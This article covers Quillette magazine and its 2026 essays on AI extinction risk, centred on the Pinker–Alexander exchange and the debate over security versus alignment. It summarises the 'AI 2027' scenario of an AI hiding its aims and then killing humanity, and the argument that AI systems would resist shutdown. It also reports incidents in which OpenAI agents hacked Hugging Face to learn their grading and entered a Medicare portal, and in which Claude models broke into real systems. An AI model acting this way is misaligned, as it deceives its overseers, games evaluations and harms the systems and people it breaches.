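# Quillette and its essays on AI risk

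## The magazine, its editor and its readers

Quillette is an Australian online magazine of long essays on politics, science, culture and technology. Claire Lehmann, a journalist with a degree in psychology, founded it in Sydney in October 2015 and still edits it. The magazine became known for articles against feminism, campus politics and limits on free speech, and for arguing that biology explains more about human behaviour than social scientists admit. It publishes less on artificial intelligence, but readers follow the subject. An essay on the limits of ChatGPT-5 ranked fifth in the list of the year's most viewed articles that Quillette (2025) published in December. In the autumn of 2026 the magazine ran a group of essays on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Most of the writers thought not, and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a detailed reply to one of them, the psychologist Steven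 Pinker.

Lehmann turned the magazine into a private company, Quillette Pty Ltd, in 2018. Quillette's about page lists her as sole director as of 2022. In *On Ten Years* (Lehmann 2025), a speech for the magazine's tenth birthday in December 2025, she still called the business "founder-owned and profitable". Its small staff includes Jamie Palmer, her first employee, who edits from London, and Jonathan Kay, who edits from Toronto. In the speech she also thanked Iona Italia, Zoe Booth and two recent hires.

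Most of Quillette's money comes from readers. In *Our New, Subscription-Based World* (2023), the editors explained why they had begun charging for access. They argued that sites funded by advertising need clicks, and that Google's and Facebook's algorithms reward writing that makes people angry. A smaller, paying audience, they said, would let the magazine take unpopular positions without losing its income. Quillette was still seeking advertisers in April 2024, when Lehmann's pitch to them, *Hi, I'm Claire*, offered sponsorships on the website, newsletter and podcast.

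Quillette has two podcasts. Kay hosts the one also called Quillette, an interview show that comes out every other week. Libsyn's *Quillette Podcast*, an undated listing for advertisers, lists 25,000 downloads an episode. In Quillette's *Podcast #284*, Kay talked with the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle about what the Luddites can teach people adapting to AI. The other podcast, Quillette Cetera, is also a conversation show.

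### How it began, and the Damore article

Lehmann has given two accounts of the founding. In the 2025 speech, she said she was training as a forensic psychologist and could not stand the confessional, trivial articles on sites such as Gawker and Jezebel. She started a blog to rebut them, and came to think that her real opponent was their business model, since a site funded by advertising earns the same whether people share an article because they admire it or hate it. She stressed that these incentives affected every political tribe.

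Claire Lehmann's account in 2018 was more political than her later one. She told Politico that she had wanted to criticise feminism, that Australian editors would not print her, and that she had been "blacklisted". She also wanted somewhere to attack what she called blank slate orthodoxy, the idea that upbringing and society make people what they are and genes hardly matter. The two accounts overlap, though. Talking to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Claire Lehmann on Speaking Freely* (2018), she dated the return of political correctness to about 2007 and partly blamed clickbait. The later account is more flattering because it presents her quarrel with the left as an objection to bad incentives.

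For almost two years few people noticed the magazine. In the summer of 2017, Google dismissed an engineer named James Damore over an internal memo proposing that biological differences help explain why men and women fare differently in technology jobs. Quillette quickly published a set of responses from academics who supported him. Lehmann told Cowen that she could move so fast because she had spent years making friends she could call on when a story broke. The website crashed soon afterwards, possibly because of heavy traffic or, as her technical staff suspected, an attack.

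The best figures on how the episode affected the magazine are the Twitter follower counts that two social scientists, Larregue and Lavau, give in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Naturalization of Gender Inequalities*: 6,932 in March 2017, about 15,500 that September, 121,000 in January 2019 and more than 215,300 in August 2021. They call the Damore article a stepping stone but add that it cannot alone account for the growth. That seems right, because the following slightly more than doubled in the months around the memo, then grew nearly eightfold over the next sixteen months, when the magazine was publishing on many other disputes.

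### Who reads it

The magazine's latest public audience figures appear to be those in Lehmann's pitch of April 2024. They are more than two years old, and she had a reason to present the magazine favourably. She claimed between 800,000 and 1.2 million page views a month, 115,000 newsletter recipients (45% of whom open a typical issue), 97,000 podcast downloads a month and over 625,000 social media followers. The editors were then publishing more than 465 articles a year.

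Subscriber counts are less clear. *The Original Heterodox Publication*, a Quillette sign-up page from about the same time, invited people to join "110,000 other subscribers". That is so close to the size of the newsletter list that it probably includes everyone who gave an email address for free, and neither figure separates out paying subscribers.

For 2026, only outside estimates of rank are available. The traffic-analysis company Similarweb (2026) ranked quillette.com 107,480th among the world's websites in March and 102,359th in May. That is well behind The Free Press (14,756th in March), National Review (21,096th) and the libertarian magazine Reason (31,594th), and a little behind City Journal. The average visit in May lasted almost six minutes and covered one and a half pages, as one would expect if readers follow a link to a single long essay and read it.

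Lehmann told Cowen that she was aiming at "the highly educated urban audience" and that plenty of people in New York and San Francisco were reading the magazine. Her evidence came from the magazine itself and dates from 2018. But much of the AI industry works in San Francisco, and a magazine with readers there has a practical reason to print essays about AI.

### What it calls itself and what others call it

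On the about page, the editors describe Quillette as "politically non-partisan" and list reason, science and humanism as their guiding values. They are more specific about politics in the 2023 editorial, which commits them to centrism and a broad, classically liberal idea of free speech. The sign-up page uses the word "heterodox", a label for writers and outlets that define themselves by dissent from views they think dominate universities and the press.

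Outsiders mostly place it further to the right. Writers at USA Today and The Outline called it libertarian-leaning in 2017. Reference works often quote the Columbia Journalism Review's description of it as "the right wing's highly influential answer to Slate", which sounds almost like a compliment out of context. Sam Thielman (2019) wrote the line in *Villains* as a caption in a gallery of the worst offenders in disinformation, where Lehmann appears with Donald Trump, Rupert Murdoch and the Saudi crown prince. In the next sentence, Thielman accuses her of publishing people who defend debunked science on race, gender and climate. The two sentences include no examples, so they are weak evidence for the accusation.

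Donna Minkowitz made the fuller case a week later in The Nation's *Why Racists (and Liberals!) Keep Writing for ‘Quillette’*. She charged that the magazine "normalizes the alt-right", the far-right movement of those years, by restating racist ideas in mild academic prose that liberals will read. Some of her evidence comes directly from the magazine. She quoted an article whose authors reported average IQ scores by race and said there were as yet no good explanations of the gaps other than genetic ones. She also described a piece alleging that journalists who covered the far right were too close to the militant left. Its author had invented research credentials, and she reported that the editors refused to take the piece down or correct his biography. Other parts of her case are weaker. She counted contributors who had appeared on a white nationalist's show, which is evidence about those contributors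 more than about the articles. She also presented the magazine as a form of creeping fascism, a conclusion that needs much more support than she offered. By her own account, the philosopher Peter Singer and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, neither of them on the right, had also written for the magazine.

When Minkowitz asked Lehmann why she published such writers, Lehmann rejected the premise of the question and did not elaborate. Lehmann and a colleague answered a similar accusation at greater length in June 2023, after a researcher at the University of Cincinnati described the magazine as more radicalising than Fox News. They responded in Quillette's *Episode 4* (2023), a podcast episode titled "Is Quillette Far-Right?" In their written introduction, they call the magazine "liberal-centrist", put the word researcher in scare quotes and point out that the Department of Homeland Security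 had awarded the critic over $300,000. The introduction focuses on the critic and does not address the magazine's articles on race and intelligence.

The editors' wider record is a better defence. In the 2023 editorial they said that old supporters had scolded them for criticising anti-democratic Trump supporters, apologists for Putin and the excesses of the "anti-woke" camp. UnHerd's *The threat to free speech from the Right* (2025) is an interview with Lehmann about that threat. A few months later Razib Khan's *Claire Lehmann*, the notes to a podcast conversation with her, described a magazine that had never explicitly aligned itself with the American right, was turning towards culture, science and the arts, and had divided some American readers by its support for Israel. Reason's *The 'Intellectual Dark Web' Is Just Rehashing Old P.C. Controversies* had earlier singled her out as less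 inflammatory than others in the so-called intellectual dark web, a loose set of commentators who saw themselves as standing up to left-leaning universities and media.

"Non-partisan" still overstates the magazine's balance. In 2018 Cowen asked Lehmann whether political correctness of the left or of the right did more damage in the United States as a whole, and she said it was probably the right's. He then asked whether she could imagine Quillette running more articles against the right's version than the left's. "Probably not," she said, because churchgoing America was not her audience. Quillette criticizes beliefs that its readers meet at work and at university, and those are mostly progressive.

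To study how Quillette's contributors argue, Larregue and Lavau searched the site for "evolutionary psychology", found 152 items published up to May 2021, and closely read the 29 in which evolutionary theory was central. The phrase "blank slate" and its variants appeared 18 times, and "sociology" and related words 58 times, usually as a target of criticism. Several contributors likened their opponents to religious believers. The criminologist Brian Boutwell held that sociology's refusal to consider genes made it no different from a religion, and Colin Wright, later an editor at the magazine, compared the social-justice view of evolution to the Catholic one. Larregue and Lavau conclude that the writers claim only to describe facts but promote a conservative picture in which inequality is natural and deserved. Because they chose the articles for their evolutionary content, their finding covers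 only one strand of a magazine that had published almost 4,000 pieces by early 2024. That strand is prominent, however, and the comparison with religion is also relevant to the magazine's essays on AI.

### Why AI

In the dispute over AI and human survival, an existential risk is the chance that something kills all of humanity or permanently ruins its future. Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs or using websites, as well as answering questions. The worry is that if a company builds a superintelligence, fails to align it and lets it act in the world, the system may pursue aims that nobody chose, and people may be unable to stop it. The two sides disagree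 about how likely each of those steps is.

Many specialists take the worry seriously. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in development, and the public then largely moved on. Critics use the name "doomers" for people who think extinction is quite possible, some of whom accept it while others find it insulting.

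Neither the 2023 editorial nor Lehmann's anniversary speech mentions AI risk, so any account of why the subject might attract Quillette is interpretation. The simplest reason is that the editorial lists "technology and futurism" among the magazine's core interests, so AI would have come up anyway. The warnings also follow a pattern that Quillette's writers already distrust. Eminent people sign a joint statement, the press repeats it in frightening language, and anyone who doubts it can look irresponsible. Lehmann complained in her speech of media that run on "panic, moralised storytelling, and simplified villains", and promised a home for writers who prize "evidence over hysteria". Someone with that outlook may well suspect a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to its cause, before looking at the technical arguments.

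Other critics of the warnings have also focused on why people believe them. Norman Lewis (2023), in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, an essay for the British magazine Spiked, treated the fear as a symptom of an elite with a low opinion of human beings. Ruby Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, read it as the return of repressed ancient anxieties, and so of little use to policymakers. Boutwell and Wright had argued similarly about sociologists. These arguments share a weakness, because explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false.

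The magazine's temperament could also have led it towards sympathy with people who fear AI, many of whom see themselves as dissenters outnumbered by an industry with a great deal of money at stake. Quillette has published some of them, but its older AI articles do lean towards reassurance. On its page of AI pieces, one essay's summary warns readers not to confuse imagining a terrible event with showing that it will happen, and another's insists that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. The second essay answers critics who had called AI racist, sexist and colonial. That dispute has nothing to do with extinction and is much closer to the magazine's usual subjects.

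## Steven Pinker's case against AI doom and Scott Alexander's reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The journalist Carl Franzen recounted the row in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), but he was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill each other. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, defended Coxon against personal smears but dismissed extinction by 2030 as fantasy.

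Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, was posting similar views on social media. He had been sceptical of AI catastrophe since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Quillette had already interviewed him about AI and many other subjects. On 20 September Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, told Pinker on X that he had called people paranoid and preposterous often enough, and offered to debate him in public, anywhere and at any time.

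### The challenge and the two letters

Pinker declined Alexander's challenge in Quillette six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), he compared it to a duel in which he chose to fire his pistol into the ground. He argued that formal debates reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward zingers and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He preferred bets, provided the predictions could be checked. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but he stood by the word "preposterous" for most extinction scenarios. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

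Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026). He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, though he had proposed one. He also called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He had explained this complaint earlier on X, saying that Pinker had made or shared personal attacks, including suggestions that people fear AI because they are male and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy.

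Pinker replied that he had criticised ideas and had never insulted Alexander. His earlier writing is a little harsher than that suggests. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he attributed a "bad epistemic habit" to people who worry about AI extinction and to parts of two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists try to reason more clearly, and effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time. Members of these groups could reasonably take a criticism of how they think personally. But Pinker also explained what he meant by the habit. He said they begin with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly, adding one doubtful assumption after another. This is a serious objection, and it applies to the scenario he attacked in November.

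### What intelligence is

Pinker first argued in his letter that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He wrote that people who predict doom instead treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, to AI and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He also argued that an intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, so thinking harder will not make it omniscient.

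Pinker had defended this view in 2022 against the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Both took part in a long email discussion with Alexander, Marcus and others about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. Aaronson and Alexander were struck by what GPT-3 could do, and Pinker and Marcus by its blunders. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a post by a blogger sympathetic to Pinker, connected his position to his research on regular and irregular verbs. That work was about the detailed mechanisms behind a mental skill, and someone who has spent years on it may well find "more intelligence" too vague to be useful.

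Alexander thinks his argument requires much weaker assumptions than Pinker supposes. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level.

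Alexander also defended the idea of a general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cited studies that found similar patterns in rats and primates, and others that compared species. He observed that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training for those tasks.

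The correlations are good evidence against the idea that each skill develops on its own, but they do not show how a model compares with a person. A new model can beat its predecessor at everything and still be far better than any human at one task and worse than a competent employee at another. Skills can also improve together without depending on one underlying ability, because companies usually give a new model more data, more computing power and better training at once.

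The absence of a known ceiling undermines any confident claim that AI will stop near the human level, but it does not show how far above that level AI will go. On that question, researchers and writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about human extinction from AI for many years, turn to history. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that computers tend to become far better than people at a task soon after they can do it at all. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

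Go suits their argument unusually well, though, because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times without learning anything about the outside world. Pinker's point about observation and experiment has little force there. It matters much more in biology, where a researcher has to wait for cells to grow.

### Pinker's forecasts and the results of 2026

Alexander's argument was stronger when he turned to Pinker's past predictions about AI. According to Alexander, Pinker first doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In the 2022 discussion, Marcus noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at sums as simple as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. In early 2023, Pinker told Harvard's news service that chatbots could not work out that someone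 alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He also said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

GPT-4 could add the trophies. By September 2026 OpenAI had a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A month later, in his post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Pinker's old opponent Aaronson described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. A specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said that the proof contained an entirely new construction. Pinker's doubts about the pace of progress were wrong, which is relevant to how much weight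 his present doubts deserve.

His claim that intelligence is uneven has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A gap that large would be surprising if a single number captured what these systems can do.

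Mathematics is also a field where Pinker's limits hardly apply, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Epoch's tasks called for judgement about what matters, which is harder to check and perhaps harder to train. So the year's results refute the forecast that language models would stay stupid, but they don't show how quickly great skill in mathematics will turn into skill at everything else.

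The dispute about intelligence settles less than either man's letter implies. Alexander's argument requires only a system that has the means to act and is better than people at the particular things that would let it defeat them, such as planning, deception and engineering. The system does not have to be omniscient or all-powerful. Pinker has to show that the limits he describes would stop a system before it became that capable, not just that no machine can know everything.

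### Why a machine would want to harm anyone

Pinker has long argued that even a very capable AI might have no wish for power. He says people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, which evolution gave to humans but which nobody has to build into a tool. Michael Shermer's notes to *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), a podcast conversation with Pinker, begin with the question of whether intelligence brings that desire. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker added that the usual stories of AI doom contradict themselves. They require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine clever enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

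The standard reply is that a system pursuing almost any goal, even one with no lust for power, has a practical reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help it succeed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an evolutionary version of the argument in an interview quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. He thought natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first, and that such systems could be dangerous without hating anyone. As for misunderstanding, a machine may know what its makers wanted and still pursue what its training rewarded.

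Pinker's argument therefore works against the film villain, and against the paperclip story if the machine misreads its instructions, but it works less well against a system that has learned the wrong goal. His question about testing is harder to answer, because engineers do test these systems. A dangerous AI would have to pass the tests while keeping aims its makers would have rejected, and "AI 2027" describes such a case.

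### "AI 2027" as a test case

Pinker's second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), was published on 23 November. It opens with a quotation about the end of the world from the "race" ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project in April 2025. The essay's first part is titled "Really? Really?", which Alexander had wanted to ask after every sentence while reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage.

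In the race ending, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and raises the stock market to about twenty times its present level. For about three months it fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, building around the people who live there. In mid-2030 it decides the people are in the way. It quietly spreads biological weapons through major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

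Pinker treats the year 2027 carelessly. He writes that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' "modal (most likely) year". A reader could easily conclude that they expected humanity to die in 2027. In fact, 2027 was their modal year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, and their scenario places the killing in mid-2030. Pinker does report that the authors' median dates were later, but he does not say what the dates were for.

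The story doesn't require the AI to be omniscient. Designing the weapons would take experiments, as Pinker's first argument implies, but by then the AI would have factories, machines and a grateful public. The difficult part comes earlier, when the AI has to hide its aims from everyone who examines it, and governments and companies have to let it run much of the physical economy.

Pinker's later case seems to put more weight on this point. Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) briefly reviews the quarrel in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In her telling, Pinker takes comfort in AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. Her satire compresses both men's arguments, but the dependence she identifies is a better question to focus on than whether intelligence is one thing or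 many. An AI that needs human engineers to keep its power stations running cannot kill them all and survive. In "AI 2027" the factories and solar panels come before the weapons, so the AI no longer depends on people by the time it attacks. Pinker's safeguard lasts only as long as people choose to keep it, and a system that was curing diseases and making everyone rich would give them strong reasons to give it up.

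The two also disagree about whether machines can suffer. Robbins reports that Pinker calls concern for their suffering "depraved", while Alexander compares doubters to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthesia. The question matters for how people should treat AI systems, but it doesn't directly affect the risk of extinction, because a machine that felt nothing could still release a virus.

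### What the odds mean

According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins reports the figure as 25 to 30% and quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". Alexander's estimate is high but not extreme among people who work on AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to be given more priority.

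The estimates are hard to compare because they answer different questions.

| Who | Estimate | Of what, and by when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | Extinction caused by AI, no date | Pinker |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | Franzen |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years | Bensinger and colleagues |
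| Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | "Existential threat", no date | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
| Over half of surveyed researchers | At least 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Alexander |

Legg's answer covers a tenfold range, and Hinton's two figures differ by a factor of five. Pinker is right that none of these figures is a measurement. In 2018 he argued more generally that risk assessments break down for very unlikely events in complex systems, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often the events occur.

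Taken literally, that argument would rule out far too much, including election forecasts. The 2028 presidential race will happen only once, yet Pinker himself remarks that Alexander's odds of extinction are higher than a betting market's odds that Marco Rubio will win the Republican nomination. The comparison makes sense only if a one-off event can have a meaningful probability. Someone who forecasts many unrelated events can also build a record. If about a fifth of the events a forecaster rates at 20% happen, that forecaster's probabilities are informative.

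A narrower version of the objection still holds. No forecaster has a record on human extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so the prediction fails Pinker's own test that people be able to check it. But people can check predictions about the earlier steps, such as when AI reaches a given level of skill, whether it deceives its testers and how much control companies give it.

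Small disagreements about how likely those steps are produce large disagreements about how likely extinction is. Suppose extinction needs five things to happen in turn: someone builds a superintelligence, it has the wrong goals, its makers fail to notice, people give it enough control, and it uses that control to kill everyone. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 33%, while someone who gives each step 60% arrives at about 8%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Pinker's 2023 complaint about chains of doubtful assumptions has force, since each added step lowers the total. The complaint is limited, however, because extinction could come by other routes, whose chances would add to the first, and 8% would still be an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry.

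Pinker's scepticism about the numbers therefore doesn't justify treating the danger as negligible, even if the odds are unknowable and Alexander is wrong to give a figure as precise as one in four. To justify that, Pinker needs his other arguments, above all the claim that people would notice a dangerous system and keep it under control.

### AI safety and AI doom

Pinker thinks AI can do harm. The dangers are real, according to the subtitle of his September letter, and the subtitle of the November essay describes it as an explanation of "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". On this view, safety is the ordinary work of finding out how a technology can hurt people and making it less likely to, while doom is the prediction that AI will probably, or quite possibly, kill everyone. A person can support safety work and reject the prediction of doom, as Marcus does. Pinker suggested in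 the September letter that talk of doom may be counterproductive.

Pinker acted on the distinction five days before the essay appeared, by signing a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported his signature in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, released the new one on 18 November. Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so a person's views on extinction can't be inferred from their signature.

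It fits Pinker's position well enough. Someone can think a company is reckless without expecting it to end the world, and can object to a firm selling a product it calls a threat to humanity. The charge about self-improving AI is harder to reconcile with his position. If such a system would remain just another limited mechanism under human control, the race to build it is much less alarming, and the complaint is mostly about hypocrisy.

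On policy, the two men are closer than their tone suggests. Robbins notes that both consider AI dangerous and want regulation. She lists liability and payment for harm among Pinker's safeguards, and reports that Alexander wants limits on computing power. This difference follows from their views of the risk. Making companies pay for damage works well when accidents are survivable, because the industry learns from each one and has a reason to be more careful. But courts could not award damages after human extinction. If Alexander's odds are even roughly right, governments have to act before the first such accident, without the trial and error that Pinker's approach relies on.

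## Essays that call the danger ordinary, and essays that fear extinction

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing Medicare's public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discussed the breach with reporters in New York later that month. His government said it had no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal health records. Officials took the portal offline and moved its data to another government site. The Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence agency, began helping with a forensic investigation.

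In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) used the breach to argue that the real danger from AI is ordinary and that the AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. Quillette published the essay on 24 September, two days before Pinker's letter to Alexander. Pinker denied that a machine could become all-powerful, while Korman was more interested in how people are affected by believing that one could.

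Korman starts from how people such as Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, picture superintelligence. Soares had warned of a machine that could begin with almost no resources and end up with "its own nukes". If a superintelligence is by definition clever enough to get past any security control, Korman reasons, cybersecurity can do very little to prevent extinction. The only remaining hope is alignment, which means making the machine not want to do harm. To show that people in the industry think this way, he quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who wrote in August that anyone hoping to contain such systems through human ingenuity was "going to have a bad time".

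Korman concludes that people like Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, are not really whistleblowers. He says they are complaining about slow progress on the one solution they believe in, and say nothing about failed security at the companies. He writes of the "doomers" that "they are the risk", because that belief draws attention away from ordinary safeguards.

### Do people who fear extinction neglect security?

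The first part of the argument is valid but trivial, because it defines a superintelligence as a machine that can defeat every safeguard. People who fear extinction don't need that definition. Whether a superintelligence in the ordinary sense could break out of a well-guarded data centre depends on the computers and the people who guard them, and Soares was making a prediction about that. He may be wrong, but showing that someone could turn his prediction into a definition does not refute it.

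The argument from there to neglecting security is even weaker. Someone who agrees with Soares about superintelligence still has good reasons to want today's agents secured. Security limits the damage they do, gives engineers time to study them, and makes it harder for thieves to copy a model. Even Roon limited his claim about alignment to "the long run".

Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published in November, is a clear counterexample. Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. He sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He also thinks people might have very little chance of controlling some systems, even ones trained entirely inside a data centre, which is close to the belief that Korman attacks. Yet he wants the companies to stop improving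 their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the American companies could no longer slow down to work on alignment, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Theft by a rival government is a different problem from an agent breaking into Medicare, but others who worry about AI's long-term dangers do write about hacking. In *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was alarmed by a wave of attacks in October on PHP, a programming language many websites use. He thought those days were probably the worst the world had seen for cybersecurity. Since January he had been complaining that OpenAI was responding to its models' growing skill at hacking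 mainly by helping people patch their software. He compared this to a drug company releasing a virus and then offering the medicine.

Some of the people who run AI research also worry about the pace of AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, reports that Pachocki wanted shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. The monitoring he mentions is the kind of safeguard Korman wants.

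Coxon's resignation post does not fit Korman's description well either. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post's opening, which accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly and "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The opening is about speed and conduct, and mentions neither alignment nor security.

Korman makes a stronger case about whom politicians listen to. In mid-September, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra briefed senators on the dangers of AI at Bernie Sanders's invitation. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, the security practitioner Rob T. Lee (2026) objected that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity, digital forensics or incident response. Lee also proposed testing whether people believe their own odds of extinction by asking who was cashing out a retirement account. This is a good joke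 but a poor test, because someone who expects a 10% chance of disaster still needs savings for the 90% chance that it doesn't happen.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

Korman's charge may apply better to the companies than to their critics. During an evaluation in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks, and said it was now investing heavily in basic security controls.

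The admission supports Korman's view that basic security mattered, but it complicates his explanation of why security was weak. Managers who expected their machines to become gods should have been better prepared than most for a break-in. Korman could answer that they were so focused on the future machine that they misjudged the one they already had. Outsiders can't settle that without knowing how OpenAI divided its money and staff between alignment and security.

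Cal Newport, a computer scientist, has a better explanation for the same suspicion. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He calls OpenAI's experiments reckless. His argument doesn't depend on how anyone defines superintelligence. He blames the people who are racing, so his argument is an odd one to use against Coxon, who said he left because of the race.

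### Bad security or bad goals

This quarrel rests on a disagreement about how to interpret the agent incidents of 2026. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many people in AI safety see an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while most security practitioners see companies that skipped basic precautions. By October, Time had covered the split in Harry Booth's *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026), which presented it as a fight over both how to control AI and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

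In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, security expert Bruce Schneier focuses on the harness, the software between the user and the model. The harness determines what the model can do and contains the controls and guardrails. Schneier adds that nothing in the OpenAI incident required a model that only OpenAI or Anthropic has. If he is right, aligning the most advanced models will not be enough, because other people can put a cheaper model in a carelessly built harness.

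The best evidence for the alignment camp comes from Anthropic. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, finding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate incident reported by UK government testers.

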